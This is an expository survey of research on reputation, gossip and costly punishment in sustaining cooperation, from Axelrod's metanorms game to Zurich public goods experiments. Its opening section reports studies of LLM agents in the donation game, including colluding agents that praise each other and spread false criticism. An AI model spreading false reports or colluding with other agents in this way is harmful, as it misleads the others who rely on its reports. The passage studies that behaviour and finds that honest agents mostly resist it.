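Reputation among software agents used to consist mostly of numbers, but language models can also exchange reasons. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), each agent reviews every interaction and decides whether it is satisfied or dissatisfied enough to gossip. If so, it chooses a listener based on its relationships and what it knows of others' reputations. This resembles village gossip fairly closely, because the agent chooses whom to tell.

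Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that this system starts with some altruistic agents, so reputation alone may not explain its cooperation. They told all their agents to pursue their own long-term interest and had them play the donation game in pairs that never met again. After each turn, the recipient could send the whole population a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Each agent acted as donor four times per game, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

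| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Gossip greatly increased cooperation in every model. The smaller gains are less certain, because results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

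The table covers an open-ended game, in which agents can gain from a good reputation. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable in this game if γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. An agent that helps loses c now and can expect to gain b in the next round, when it is the recipient. But universal refusal is stable too, so the proof shows only that gossip makes cooperation possible. When the game had a known last round, helping was not in the agents' interest, and the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping. The reasoning models therefore seem to have cooperated because a good reputation benefited them, so their cooperation can be relied on only while that incentive lasts.

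The agents coped with some kinds of abuse. When the researchers added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair because they compared the messages with their own experience.

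These agents had an easier task than villagers do. Everyone received every message directly from a witness and could consult the full record later. In Conte and Paolucci's terms, the witnesses were publishing images, and nobody had to judge a rumour that had passed through several speakers. A harder test would limit each agent to a few contacts and let it repeat what it had heard without naming the source.

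Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, several models did worse than with full messages. One likely reason is that a 0, as in image scoring, doesn't show whether the donor was enforcing the norm or breaking it. With a full message, agents can learn that the donor refused because the recipient was a known cheat.

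## Why anyone pays the cost of enforcement

A villager who refuses the fifth fisher credit saves something by refusing, but a neighbour who cuts the fisher's net loses an afternoon's work. If the fisher then stops at ten fish, everyone on the lake benefits as much as the neighbour, so each of them would rather leave the job to somebody else. Benefiting from enforcement while leaving the burden to others is called second-order free riding. People who do this may still keep to the limit themselves.

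### Enforcement as a public good

When one of four players in the public goods game free rides, that player earns 44 tokens and the three contributors earn 24 each. Suppose each contributor can now spend 3 tokens to take 9 from the free rider.

| Contributors who punish | Each punisher keeps | Each contributor who abstains keeps | Free rider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | – | 17 |
| 2 | 21 | 24 | 26 |
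| 1 | 21 | 24 | 35 |
| 0 | – | 24 | 44 |

Two fines leave the free rider with less than the 32 tokens they would have earned by contributing. A contributor who leaves the fining to the other two therefore saves 3 tokens, and free riding is still deterred. But if two contributors reason this way, only one fines the free rider, who then keeps 35 tokens, more than they would have earned by contributing.

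In a single round, no contributor gains by punishing. If another round follows, a free rider who reforms will raise each contributor's earnings from 24 to 32. One contributor's fine makes this difference only if exactly one of the other two also punishes. If each of them punishes with probability x, the chance of that is 2x(1 − x), and a fine pays for itself in the next round if

8 × 2x(1 − x) > 3,

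which holds when x is between 25% and 75%. A contributor who is fairly sure that the others will punish has no reason to join in, and neither does one who is fairly sure that they won't. With ten more rounds to come, the range widens to between about 2% and 98%. Groups that expect to stay together therefore have a much better chance of finding a punisher, at least when they are small enough for one person's fine to matter.

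### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a population in which agents lowered their own payoffs whenever they enforced a norm. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) described his rules and reran the simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

Twenty agents take turns at an opportunity to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points and makes each of the other 19 lose 1, so the population loses 16 overall. Each opportunity has a known probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any particular agent will see the defection. An agent that sees one can give up 2 points to reduce the defector's score by 9.

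Two traits determine what an agent does, and each has eight possible levels from 0 to 1. Boldness is the highest risk of being seen that the agent will accept. An agent with boldness 3/7, for example, defects whenever S, the chance of being seen, is below 43%. Vengefulness is the probability that the agent punishes a defection it has seen.

After four rounds, agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, with a small chance of mutation. The population stays at 20.

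Axelrod ran this game five times, for 100 generations each. *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) reports that the norm collapsed in two runs, which ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. Two others ended with little of either trait, and only one ended with low boldness and high vengefulness. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the end. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of a million generations each.

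A lone punisher can lose far more than each agent it punishes. If 19 agents defect at every opportunity, a single fully vengeful agent sees about half of their defections and loses 19 points a round punishing them. Each defector loses only 4.5 points a round from this punishment, so the punisher falls another 14.5 points behind each of them every round and soon leaves no offspring.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

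Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcement. In his metanorms game, an agent that sees a defection and does not punish it can be punished itself. Each of the 18 remaining agents may notice the failure, again with probability S, and can then give up 2 points to take 9 from that agent. In all five runs, the population ended with low boldness and high vengefulness.

Suppose that every agent is fully vengeful. A defector gains 3 points and can expect to lose 9 × 19 × S = 171S. Each of the others loses 1 point and can expect to pay 2S for punishing. Agents reproduce by doing better than one another, so defecting is worthwhile only if

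3 − 171S > −1 − 2S,

or S < 4/169, which is about 2.4%. An agent that sees a defection and looks away saves 2 points but can expect to lose 9 × 18 × S = 162S. Looking away therefore pays only when S is below about 1.2%.

The metanorm seems to raise the same problem again, because punishing agents that fail to punish also lowers the punisher's own payoff. Axelrod's model avoids this by assuming that one trait governs both kinds of punishment, so no agent can punish defectors and let shirkers off. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, since agents that punished only defectors would get higher payoffs and spread.

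The link is somewhat plausible, because a fisher who is angry about overfishing may also be angry with those who tolerate it, though probably much less so. Galan and Izquierdo quote Yamagishi and Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at somebody who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

### Why the norm collapsed in longer runs

Using more computing power than Axelrod had, Galan and Izquierdo ran his metanorms game 1,000 times. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as he had found, but it had usually collapsed by a million generations.

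A successful norm weakens the incentive to enforce it. Once boldness is very low, the few remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone will see. An agent that sees one can safely leave it unpunished, because the others are unlikely to have noticed. Less vengeful agents then do slightly better than the rest. As they spread, failing to punish becomes safer still, until a bold mutant can defect without being punished and leave more offspring than any other agent.

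The other reason is chance. When nobody defects, all agents score the same, whether they are vengeful or not. Average vengefulness can then drift up or down from one generation to the next, and if a defector appears while it is low, the norm collapses. Similarly, if everyone on the lake kept to ten fish for a generation, the villagers might lose their willingness to confront people and not notice the change.

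Galan and Izquierdo also varied assumptions that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily.

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapsed much sooner |
| Cost and penalty for punishing shirkers both cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Reproduction decided by contests between random pairs | Collapsed quickly |
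| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Lasted in almost all runs |

The last result follows from the same mechanism, though it looks backwards. With a gain of 10, fully vengeful agents benefit from defecting when S is below 11/169, or about 6.5%. More of the defections are therefore visible enough for others to catch an agent that ignores them, which keeps vengefulness high. A norm may be easier to maintain when people break it occasionally than when they almost never do.

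The second row is the most damaging to Axelrod's conclusion. In his version, an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. With the smaller penalty of 0.9, an agent that looks away can expect to lose only 16.2S, so it does better by looking away whenever S is below about 12%. Mahmoud and colleagues object that collapse was inevitable under these numbers, because agents still lost 2 points for punishing a defector while the penalty for not punishing had shrunk. Their arithmetic is right, but if people really do punish tolerance much less severely than the offence itself, the version that collapses is more realistic.

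### Repairing the model

In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), the same group traced much of the collapse to a quirk in the reproduction rule. When nobody defects, every score is zero and so is the standard deviation. Every agent therefore counts as "one standard deviation above average" and leaves two offspring, and the program discards half of the resulting agents at random. In one such step, average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 by chance. When the researchers limited each agent to one offspring in this situation, the share of runs that ended in collapse fell from about 70% to 13%.

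Mutation also had a complicated effect. At a rate of 0.1%, 40% of the corrected runs collapsed, while at 0.01% none did. Because the conclusion depends so much on the details of inheritance, it gives little guidance about villages, where reproduction does not depend on scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues then replaced inheritance with learning, which is closer to how people and software agents change their behaviour. Agents that copied the single most successful agent eventually lost the norm. The top scorer had often defected without being punished, and its strategy failed once everyone used it. Agents that copied a randomly chosen above-average agent kept the norm for a million steps. But this worked only when agents could punish others for not punishing a defector, even if they had not seen the defection themselves. When the researchers required them to have seen it, the norm collapsed in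 every run.

Learning from experience worked better. Each agent kept separate tallies of the points it had gained or lost by defecting, lost by punishing others, and lost when others punished it for failing to punish. If its total score was below average, it adjusted each trait by one level. For example, it became less bold if defecting had lost it points, and more vengeful if failing to punish had lost it more points than punishing. The norm lasted in all runs, even when agents could punish only what they had seen. Small steps helped because one lucky defector could no longer change the whole population at once. But the agents still needed to know the average score, and the penalties for defecting were as severe as Axelrod's.

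Who can see whom also matters. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on some 6,000 different networks, where agents could observe and punish only those they were linked to. To punish a shirker, an agent had to be linked to both the shirker and the defector. The norm did better in networks with many groups of three agents who were all linked to one another. For a given number of such groups, it did worse when there were more links. The norm was in place 95% of the time on one network and collapsed 95% of the time on another. On the lake, a metanorm has a better chance if the fisher's neighbours also know each other, because each can then see whether the others let the sixteen fish pass.

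### Punishing together

A neighbour who confronts the fifth fisher alone may get hurt, while four who go together probably won't. In 2010 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles built a model on this observation, in which the punishers' combined losses from punishing a free rider shrink as more people take part. Members first signal, at a small loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too.

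Suppose that a lone neighbour who confronts the fisher loses the equivalent of four fish, but a group of four loses only one fish between them, or a quarter each. If too few neighbours are willing, nobody goes, and the willing ones have lost only the effort of asking around. Coordinating in this way solves the problem of Axelrod's lone punisher, who loses something with every defection he punishes in a population of defectors and achieves nothing. Boyd and his co-authors found that coordinated punishers could spread from small numbers and that their groups ended up better off.

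Coordination does not remove second-order free riding. In the public goods game with fines of 9 tokens, two contributors could agree that each will punish if the other does, so that neither wastes 3 tokens on a single fine, which is too small to deter anyone. The third contributor would still keep 24 tokens while they kept 21. But each of the two would know that the plan fails without them, which gives them a reason to pay if they expect to play again.

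People can also coordinate to punish those who cooperate, which is called antisocial punishment. Three fishers who want to overfish can punish two who object as easily as three who object can punish two who overfish. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy in their model, including antisocial punishment. Coordinated punishment still emerged, but antisocial and opportunistic strategies limited its stability. Models that leave out such strategies therefore make coordination look safer than it is.

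Sometimes a group needs no agreement about who will punish, because everyone can see who should. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which group members differed in how cheaply they could punish. They tacitly left the job to the strongest member, who often took it on, even at a net loss. Diekmann and Przepiorka suggest that centralised punishment could have begun this way. The other members are second-order free riders, but the norm is still enforced because one punisher is enough. The arrangement works less well when the strongest member is the one breaking the norm.

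### Withholding help from shirkers

Another answer is a penalty that agents lose nothing by imposing. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), which applies metanorms to language-model agents, describes indirect reciprocity as an alternative that spares agents the short-term loss of punishing. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd modeled this idea in 2004. In their model, group members first have one chance to contribute to a shared project. They then have repeated chances to help one another, and they refuse to help anyone who did not contribute.

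In the public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing. Suppose that help costs the giver 1 token and is worth 3 to the receiver, so that a member in good standing gains 2 tokens from each pair of turns, one giving and one receiving. A free rider loses this income if everybody refuses to help. Contributing therefore earns more than free riding if the group will have more than six such pairs of turns after the project ends. Each refusal also saves the would-be giver a token, so nobody is tempted to leave the penalty to others.

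This is the neatest solution in theory, but it works only if neighbours largely agree about who deserves help. The village also has to connect help with boats to what each fisher catches. Fishers could instead help each other with boats while treating a neighbour's catch as a private matter. That arrangement would also be stable, and the model does not explain why a village would end up with one rather than the other.

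Refusing to help also punishes people only as much as they need the help. A rich fisher with a crew of relatives can do without the neighbours' favours, so somebody will have to do something more burdensome than refusing a favour to stop that fisher.

### Punishment as a signal

Punishers might make up for what they lose by punishing through how onlookers treat them afterward. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2016 that punishing on someone else's behalf can be a costly signal, an act that conveys something about a person because others would lose too much by imitating it. In their account, people who have good reason to treat others well also lose less, on balance, by punishing. Onlookers can therefore reasonably infer that a punisher is trustworthy and choose the punisher as a partner.

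If that is right, people should punish more when others are watching, and most of all when they are competing to be chosen as partners. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, tested this with 2,253 people online. One player divided 50 cents either equally or 45 to 5. A third party, whom the division did not affect, had a separate 50 cents and could choose to spend some of it if the division was unfair. In some groups, each cent spent took one cent from the unfair player, and in others it gave one cent to the victim.

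The third parties then competed in pairs for a place in a trust game with a bystander, who had 30 cents and could send the third party any part of it. The experimenters tripled what the bystander sent, and the third party decided how much to return. Some bystanders knew nothing about the third parties' earlier behaviour, some knew about it but got a partner at random, and some could use it to choose between the two.

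| | Third parties who could punish | Third parties who could help |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending | 9 cents | 16 cents |
| Share who spent nothing | 58% | 29% |
| Bystander chose the one who had spent more | 36 of 56 times (64%) | 63 of 65 times (97%) |

Third parties spent about 5 cents more on punishment when the bystander would find out what they had done. The increase was about 8 cents when they were also competing for the bystander to choose them, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

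The results supported part of the signalling account. Third parties who had spent more on punishing or helping returned more money in the trust game, so bystanders were right to trust them more. But punishing was a weaker signal than helping, because people who declined to punish were often still trustworthy, while those who declined to help were likely not to be. Batistoni and colleagues point out that people may punish out of spite as well as fairness, so bystanders have more trouble inferring the motive.

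The rewards also seem too small to start a contest. Bystanders sent 18 cents on average, which tripled to 54, and third parties returned about a third of what they received. Being chosen was therefore worth roughly 36 cents. Outspending a rival on punishment raised the chance of being chosen from 36% to 64%, a gain of about 10 cents, while outspending a rival on help was worth more than three times as much. Many participants misunderstood part of the instructions, but excluding these participants did not substantially change the results for spending.

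A reputation for fairness can thus make up for some of what a punisher loses. It is less likely to explain why a neighbour punishes when they could help the victim instead. In Jordan's own experiments, observers learned less about a person from their punishing when that person could have helped instead. On the lake, a neighbour who wants to look trustworthy would do better to bring fish to the families who went short than to cut the fifth fisher's net.

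### Better treatment for the punisher

The simplest explanation is that punishers gain when the target behaves better. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) argues that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from games in which punishers could expect to come out ahead. Suppose that one contributor in the public goods game spends 5 tokens to take 15 from the free rider, who is left with 29 but would have had 32 by contributing. If the free rider contributes in the next round, the punisher earns 8 tokens more than before, a net gain of 3 after subtracting the 5 spent. The other two contributors also earn 8 more each without spending anything, so they do better than the punisher, but the punisher still does better than if nobody had punished.

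This explanation doesn't require punishers to care about the group. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested it against the view that people evolved to punish in order to uphold group norms. If punishers are defending norms, they should punish habitual violators more, no matter whom the violators have wronged, and should then be less willing to cooperate with them. If punishers are bargaining for better treatment, they should mainly punish partners they intend to keep cooperating with, because they gain nothing by changing how someone treats them if they will never deal with that person again.

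The experimenters ran two studies with 212 students, who believed they were playing against other people but were playing against a computer program. In the second study, a student had 100 points and could split them equally with a partner or entrust them all to the partner. Entrusted points doubled to 200, and the partner returned either a fair 100 or a selfish 25. After a selfish return, the student could spend 15 points to take 165 from the partner, which left both with 10. The roles then reversed, and the partner always trusted the student. Before each game, students saw how the partner had treated them and one other person in an earlier game.

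Students punished 47% of selfish partners in the first study and 64% in the second. A partner's record of cheating other people did not affect these rates. The odds that a student would later cooperate with a selfish partner were 11 to 13 times higher if the student had punished that partner. For example, if students who had not punished had a 50% chance of cooperating, those who had punished would have a chance of more than 90%. Students treated the partners they had punished about as well as those who had been fair from the start.

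These results are strong evidence against the idea that people punish in proportion to how often someone breaks norms, but weaker evidence that people don't care about norms at all. A neighbour who imposes a normative sanction wants the fisher to accept the limit, and has good reason to cooperate once the matter is settled. Communities often treat a paid fine or an apology as settling the offence, although Krasnow and colleagues consider it implausible that punishment would do this. The partner's trust in the second round may also have looked like remorse. And students who were cooperative by temperament may have been readier both to punish selfishness and to return trust, without planning one for the sake of the other.

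The studies also looked only at victims, so students never had the chance to punish someone who had cheated another person but not them. That case is the hardest to explain if people punish to get better treatment, because a bystander who will not meet the offender again has nothing to bargain for. Batistoni and colleagues cite laboratory and field experiments in which such bystanders do punish, and note that targets in experiments seldom treat their punishers better afterwards. Krasnow and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a bargaining strategy may have evolved because it worked often enough in the past, even if many attempts fail.

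On the lake, direct gain could explain why a neighbour whose fishing spot suffers most from the sixteen fish is the first to object, but it does less to explain why a villager who never fishes joins in.

### Norms that harm the group

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proved in 1992 that if metanorms can sustain enforcement, they can sustain it for almost any norm. Their model includes agents with "moralistic" strategies, who follow the norm, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish.

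Suppose that n people follow such a strategy. Obeying the norm costs each of them c, punishing somebody costs k, and every punisher makes the target lose p. A person who breaks the norm faces n − 1 punishers, so obeying pays if

c < (n − 1)p.

A person who fails to punish a violator faces the n − 2 others, so punishing pays if

k < (n − 2)p.

Neither condition depends on whether the norm benefits the group. If each of the five fishers can make another lose three fish by giving up one, they will all obey any rule that requires them to give up fewer than twelve fish, since the other four could make a rule-breaker lose twelve. They will also all punish anyone who breaks the rule, since each would lose one fish by punishing and nine by not punishing. A rule to leave enough fish to breed meets these conditions, and so does a rule to throw away half of every catch.

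Under a norm that also calls for punishing people who fail to punish violators, enforcers give up almost nothing once everybody obeys, because they only have to punish an occasional mistake. Suppose five fishers are expected to share their catch under such a norm. They may all privately wish to be rid of it, but the first to keep the whole catch would lose twelve fish, and the first to leave that unpunished would lose nine. They could end the norm by agreeing to abandon it together, provided that proposing this does not count as a violation.

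The proof shows that harmful norms can persist, but not that they are as likely as useful ones. People may not be equally willing to enforce both. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In some groups most partners cooperated, and in others most defected. People were much less likely to punish cooperators among defectors than defectors among cooperators. If they simply enforced whatever was common, they would have punished both as readily.

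This gives norms of cooperation an initial advantage, but it offers less protection against a harmful custom that doesn't look selfish. A fisher who refuses to feed the gulls could easily seem greedy to neighbours who have just thrown away five fish each, and they might punish the refusal for the same reason they would punish free riding.

### What people regard as a proper response

Real communities also have metanorms that restrain punishers. In a 2021 study, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked 22,863 people in 57 countries how appropriate responses such as confrontation, gossip and avoidance would be when somebody broke a norm of cooperation or behaved oddly in public.

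In every country, the less appropriate people found a behaviour, the more appropriate they found these penalties for it. This fits a general expectation that a penalty should match the offence. Countries differed in which penalties they accepted, but each country's preferences held across different kinds of violation. Where people disapproved more of physical confrontation and ostracism, they tended to approve more of gossip.

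The convenience samples included many students, and the answers concern what people approve of, which may differ from what they do. Still, the pattern suggests that people can be penalised for how they punish, whereas Axelrod's agents risked a penalty only for punishing too little. In a village that accepts gossip but condemns confrontation, a neighbour who cuts a net spends an afternoon doing it and may lose standing as well. A neighbour who complains to the boatbuilder instead gives up very little and has the village's approval.

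## When punishment restores cooperation among people

Punishing a free rider can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because a fine destroys money. In the game where four players hold 20 tokens each, the group earns 116 tokens in a round with three full contributors and one free rider. If each contributor then spends 3 tokens to take 9 from the free rider, the contributors lose 9 in total and the free rider loses 27. That leaves the group with 80 tokens, as many as if nobody had contributed.

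If the free rider reforms, the group earns 128 tokens a round instead of 116, so it takes three rounds to recover the 36 tokens that the fines destroyed. This assumes that the three contributors would otherwise have kept contributing. If they would have stopped, the group would have earned only 80 tokens a round, so punishment gains it 48 a round and one round is enough to recover the loss. Whether a group benefits therefore depends on how the free rider reacts to punishment and on what would have happened without it.

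### The Zurich experiments

Most later research builds on an experiment with 112 students in Zurich, which Fehr and Gächter (2000) describe in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. The students played this game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten penalty points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Giving someone one point cost the punisher one token, and giving them ten cost 30.

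The experimenters kept some groups together and reshuffled others after every round. Even in the fixed groups, players could not link a person's contributions from one round to the next, so nobody could build a reputation.

The students behaved very differently from players who care only about money and know this about each other. Among such players, punishment would make no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the tenth and last round, when it is too late to benefit, so nobody would contribute in that round. The same reasoning would then apply to the ninth round, and so on back to the first.

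| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In fixed groups that played both with and without punishment, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it.

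The threat of punishment alone had a large effect. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had received a punishment point, and fell as soon as the experimenters removed it. The threat was credible. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, and so lost about two thirds of that round's earnings.

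In fixed groups, players who had held something back and received punishment points gave more in the next round in 89% of cases. Some of them would probably have given more anyway, since contributions were rising and a player who has just given very little has more room to go up than down. The comparison between rounds with and without punishment is better evidence that punishment worked.

Earnings took longer to improve. In a longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that groups earned about 40% less in the first round with punishment than in the first round without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. By the tenth round, the gain was about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones.

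Even then, fines and the cost of imposing them took away roughly half of what punishment had gained by raising contributions. A player's average earnings before any fines are 20 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. In the last round, that is 30.9 tokens for fixed groups with punishment and 21.9 for those without, so higher contributions alone would have put the groups with punishment 41% ahead.

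The longer version also describes sessions in which no two players met twice. Players in these sessions contributed and punished much as those in the reshuffled groups did, even in the last round. They were therefore willing to pay for an improvement that could only benefit strangers, although this doesn't show that strangers would improve in every setting.

Ten rounds may be too few to judge punishment if its costs come early and its benefits come later. In a 2008 study of longer games by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, punishment left both groups and individuals better off in the long run, according to *Discover* magazine, as the gains from cooperation grew and the cost of punishment shrank. But Ambrus and Greiner's fifty-round game with unreliable records showed that a long game does not guarantee this result.

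### Punishing people who contribute

The Zurich students seldom punished people who gave more than average. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) tested whether students elsewhere behaved the same way, using one experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Minsk, Seoul and Muscat. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each penalty point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

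Students in all the cities punished people who had given less than the punisher, and the amounts did not differ much between cities. Antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues measured as punishment of anyone who had given at least as much as the punisher, varied far more. Students in Boston did very little of it, while students in some other cities, such as Muscat, punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders.

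Average contributions ranged across cities from 29% to 90% of the endowment when students could punish one another, and from about 25% to 58% when they could not. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute, much as penalties for sharing did in Alam and Rai's experiments. A player gains by giving all 20 tokens instead of none only if this lowers the fines they can expect by more than 12 tokens. If free riders can expect to lose 18 tokens and full contributors nothing, contributing is better by 6 tokens. If full contributors can expect to lose 9, free riding is better by 3, even though the fine for it is still 18. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found that in cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less for each penalty point they received (the correlation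 across the 16 cities was −0.87).

Revenge probably explains some of this punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but they could guess it was someone who had contributed a lot. After receiving penalty points, they punished high contributors more in the next round. Similarly, a fisher on the lake whose net was cut might suspect everyone who keeps to the limit of ten and cut one of their nets at random.

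People can have other reasons to punish someone who gave as much as they did. Answers to Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire included mistakes, a wish to earn more than the others, and the view that even an above-average contribution was too low. If two players each give 5 tokens and one fines the other, Herrmann and colleagues' measure counts the fine as antisocial, but the punisher may have wanted both of them to give more. The measure therefore somewhat overstates how many people object to cooperation itself.

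Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of acts such as tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the option to punish benefits a group only if the group also has strong norms of cooperation. That may well be true, but 16 groups of students are too few to show whether weak institutions cause antisocial punishment or something else causes both.

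### Retaliation

A fisher on the lake usually knows who cut their net and can cut that neighbour's net in return. In most of the early experiments, players could not retaliate in this way because the experimenters concealed who had punished whom.

*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) summarises an experiment in which Nikiforakis added a stage where players could retaliate against their punishers. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, and fear of retaliation made people less willing to punish free riders. Contributions stayed higher than in a game with no punishment, but lower than in a game with punishment and no retaliation. Earnings were lower than in either of those games.

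The expected loss from punishing rises quickly with the chance of retaliation. Suppose a punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from a target, and the target retaliates in the same way a quarter of the time. The punisher's expected loss is then 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 tokens instead of 1. The group's expected loss from each act of punishment rises from 4 tokens to 5.

Retaliation could do worse damage by starting a feud. Nikiforakis and Engelmann tested this by letting players keep punishing one another for as many stages as they liked. Feuds were rare, because people took care not to start them. But when players could recognise one another from round to round and hold grudges, they became much less willing to punish free riders, and contributions declined. Fishers on a lake might therefore avoid feuds only because nobody dares to confront the one who took sixteen.

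In an experiment by Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, some players at this stage took revenge, but players also punished people who had failed to punish low contributors, as Axelrod's metanorm requires. The option to retaliate still lowered cooperation overall.

Andrighetto and colleagues tested whether talk could prevent this damage. They repeated their Valencia experiment on fines and messages with 192 students, adding a second stage of punishment to rounds 11 to 20. In some groups, players could again send a message with the first punishment. In others, anyone who punished in the second stage had to send the target a message. The table shows averages per player per round.

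| Messages in rounds 11–20 | Contribution, rounds 1–10 | Contribution, rounds 11–20 | Earnings, rounds 1–10 | Earnings, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 10.0 | 25.1 | 22.6 |
| With the first punishment | 11.1 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| With the second punishment | 8.2 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 25.7 |
| With both | 9.2 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 25.7 |

Groups with either kind of message contributed significantly more than groups with none, and having both kinds didn't raise contributions further. In all three versions with messages, contributions rose by several tokens but earnings barely changed, because punishment used up most of the gain. Still, contributions usually fall over time when nobody can punish, so these groups probably did better than they would have without punishment.

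This result is weak evidence that people retaliate less when they have to justify it. The experimenters did not ask for a justification because they thought even using the word would influence the players too much. Many messages were just friendly or told the target how much to contribute, and some were blank. There was also only some indication that retaliation fell. As in the earlier Valencia experiment, the messages may simply have helped players agree on how much to contribute.

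### One experiment with 360 conditions

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why punishment helps in one and hurts in another. The Zurich and Valencia games, for example, differed in the price of punishment, the number of rounds and what players could learn about each other. To address this, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, in 360 combinations, in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. Groups had from 2 to 20 players and played from 1 to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward one another, and some could see everyone's earnings. They tested every setting with and without punishment, using 7,100 participants recruited online.

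To compare such different games, they needed a measure of success that did not depend on how much money each game offered. They used

(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

They call this normalized efficiency and subtract all fines and punishers' costs from the group's earnings. In the four-player game, a group earns 80 tokens a round if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody does. A group with one unpunished free rider earns 116, so its efficiency is (116 − 80) / (128 − 80) = 0.75. If all three contributors punish as in the example above, efficiency falls to 0. More punishment could push it below 0, and rewards can raise it above 1.

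The researchers first tested 320 conditions once each. In a second wave, they tested 40 new conditions, each with 8 to 12 groups, to check the results more precisely.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment clearly raised contributions in both waves. It also lowered average efficiency in both, but the evidence for this is weaker. If punishment had no average effect on efficiency, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the second wave about 6% of the time.

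These figures also allow a rough estimate of the losses from punishment. In a game without fines or rewards, normalized efficiency equals the share of the endowment that players contribute. The rise in contributions from 73% to 80% would therefore have raised efficiency by about 0.07 if punishment had been free. Efficiency instead fell by 0.08, so punishment in the first wave destroyed about 0.15, roughly twice what the extra contributions produced.

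One reason for the poor result is that these groups already contributed 73% of their tokens without punishment, so they had less room to improve than the groups in Zurich. Fixed groups there contributed only 38% without punishment, and far less by the end. Even when a group has less to gain, its members can still waste money on fining each other.

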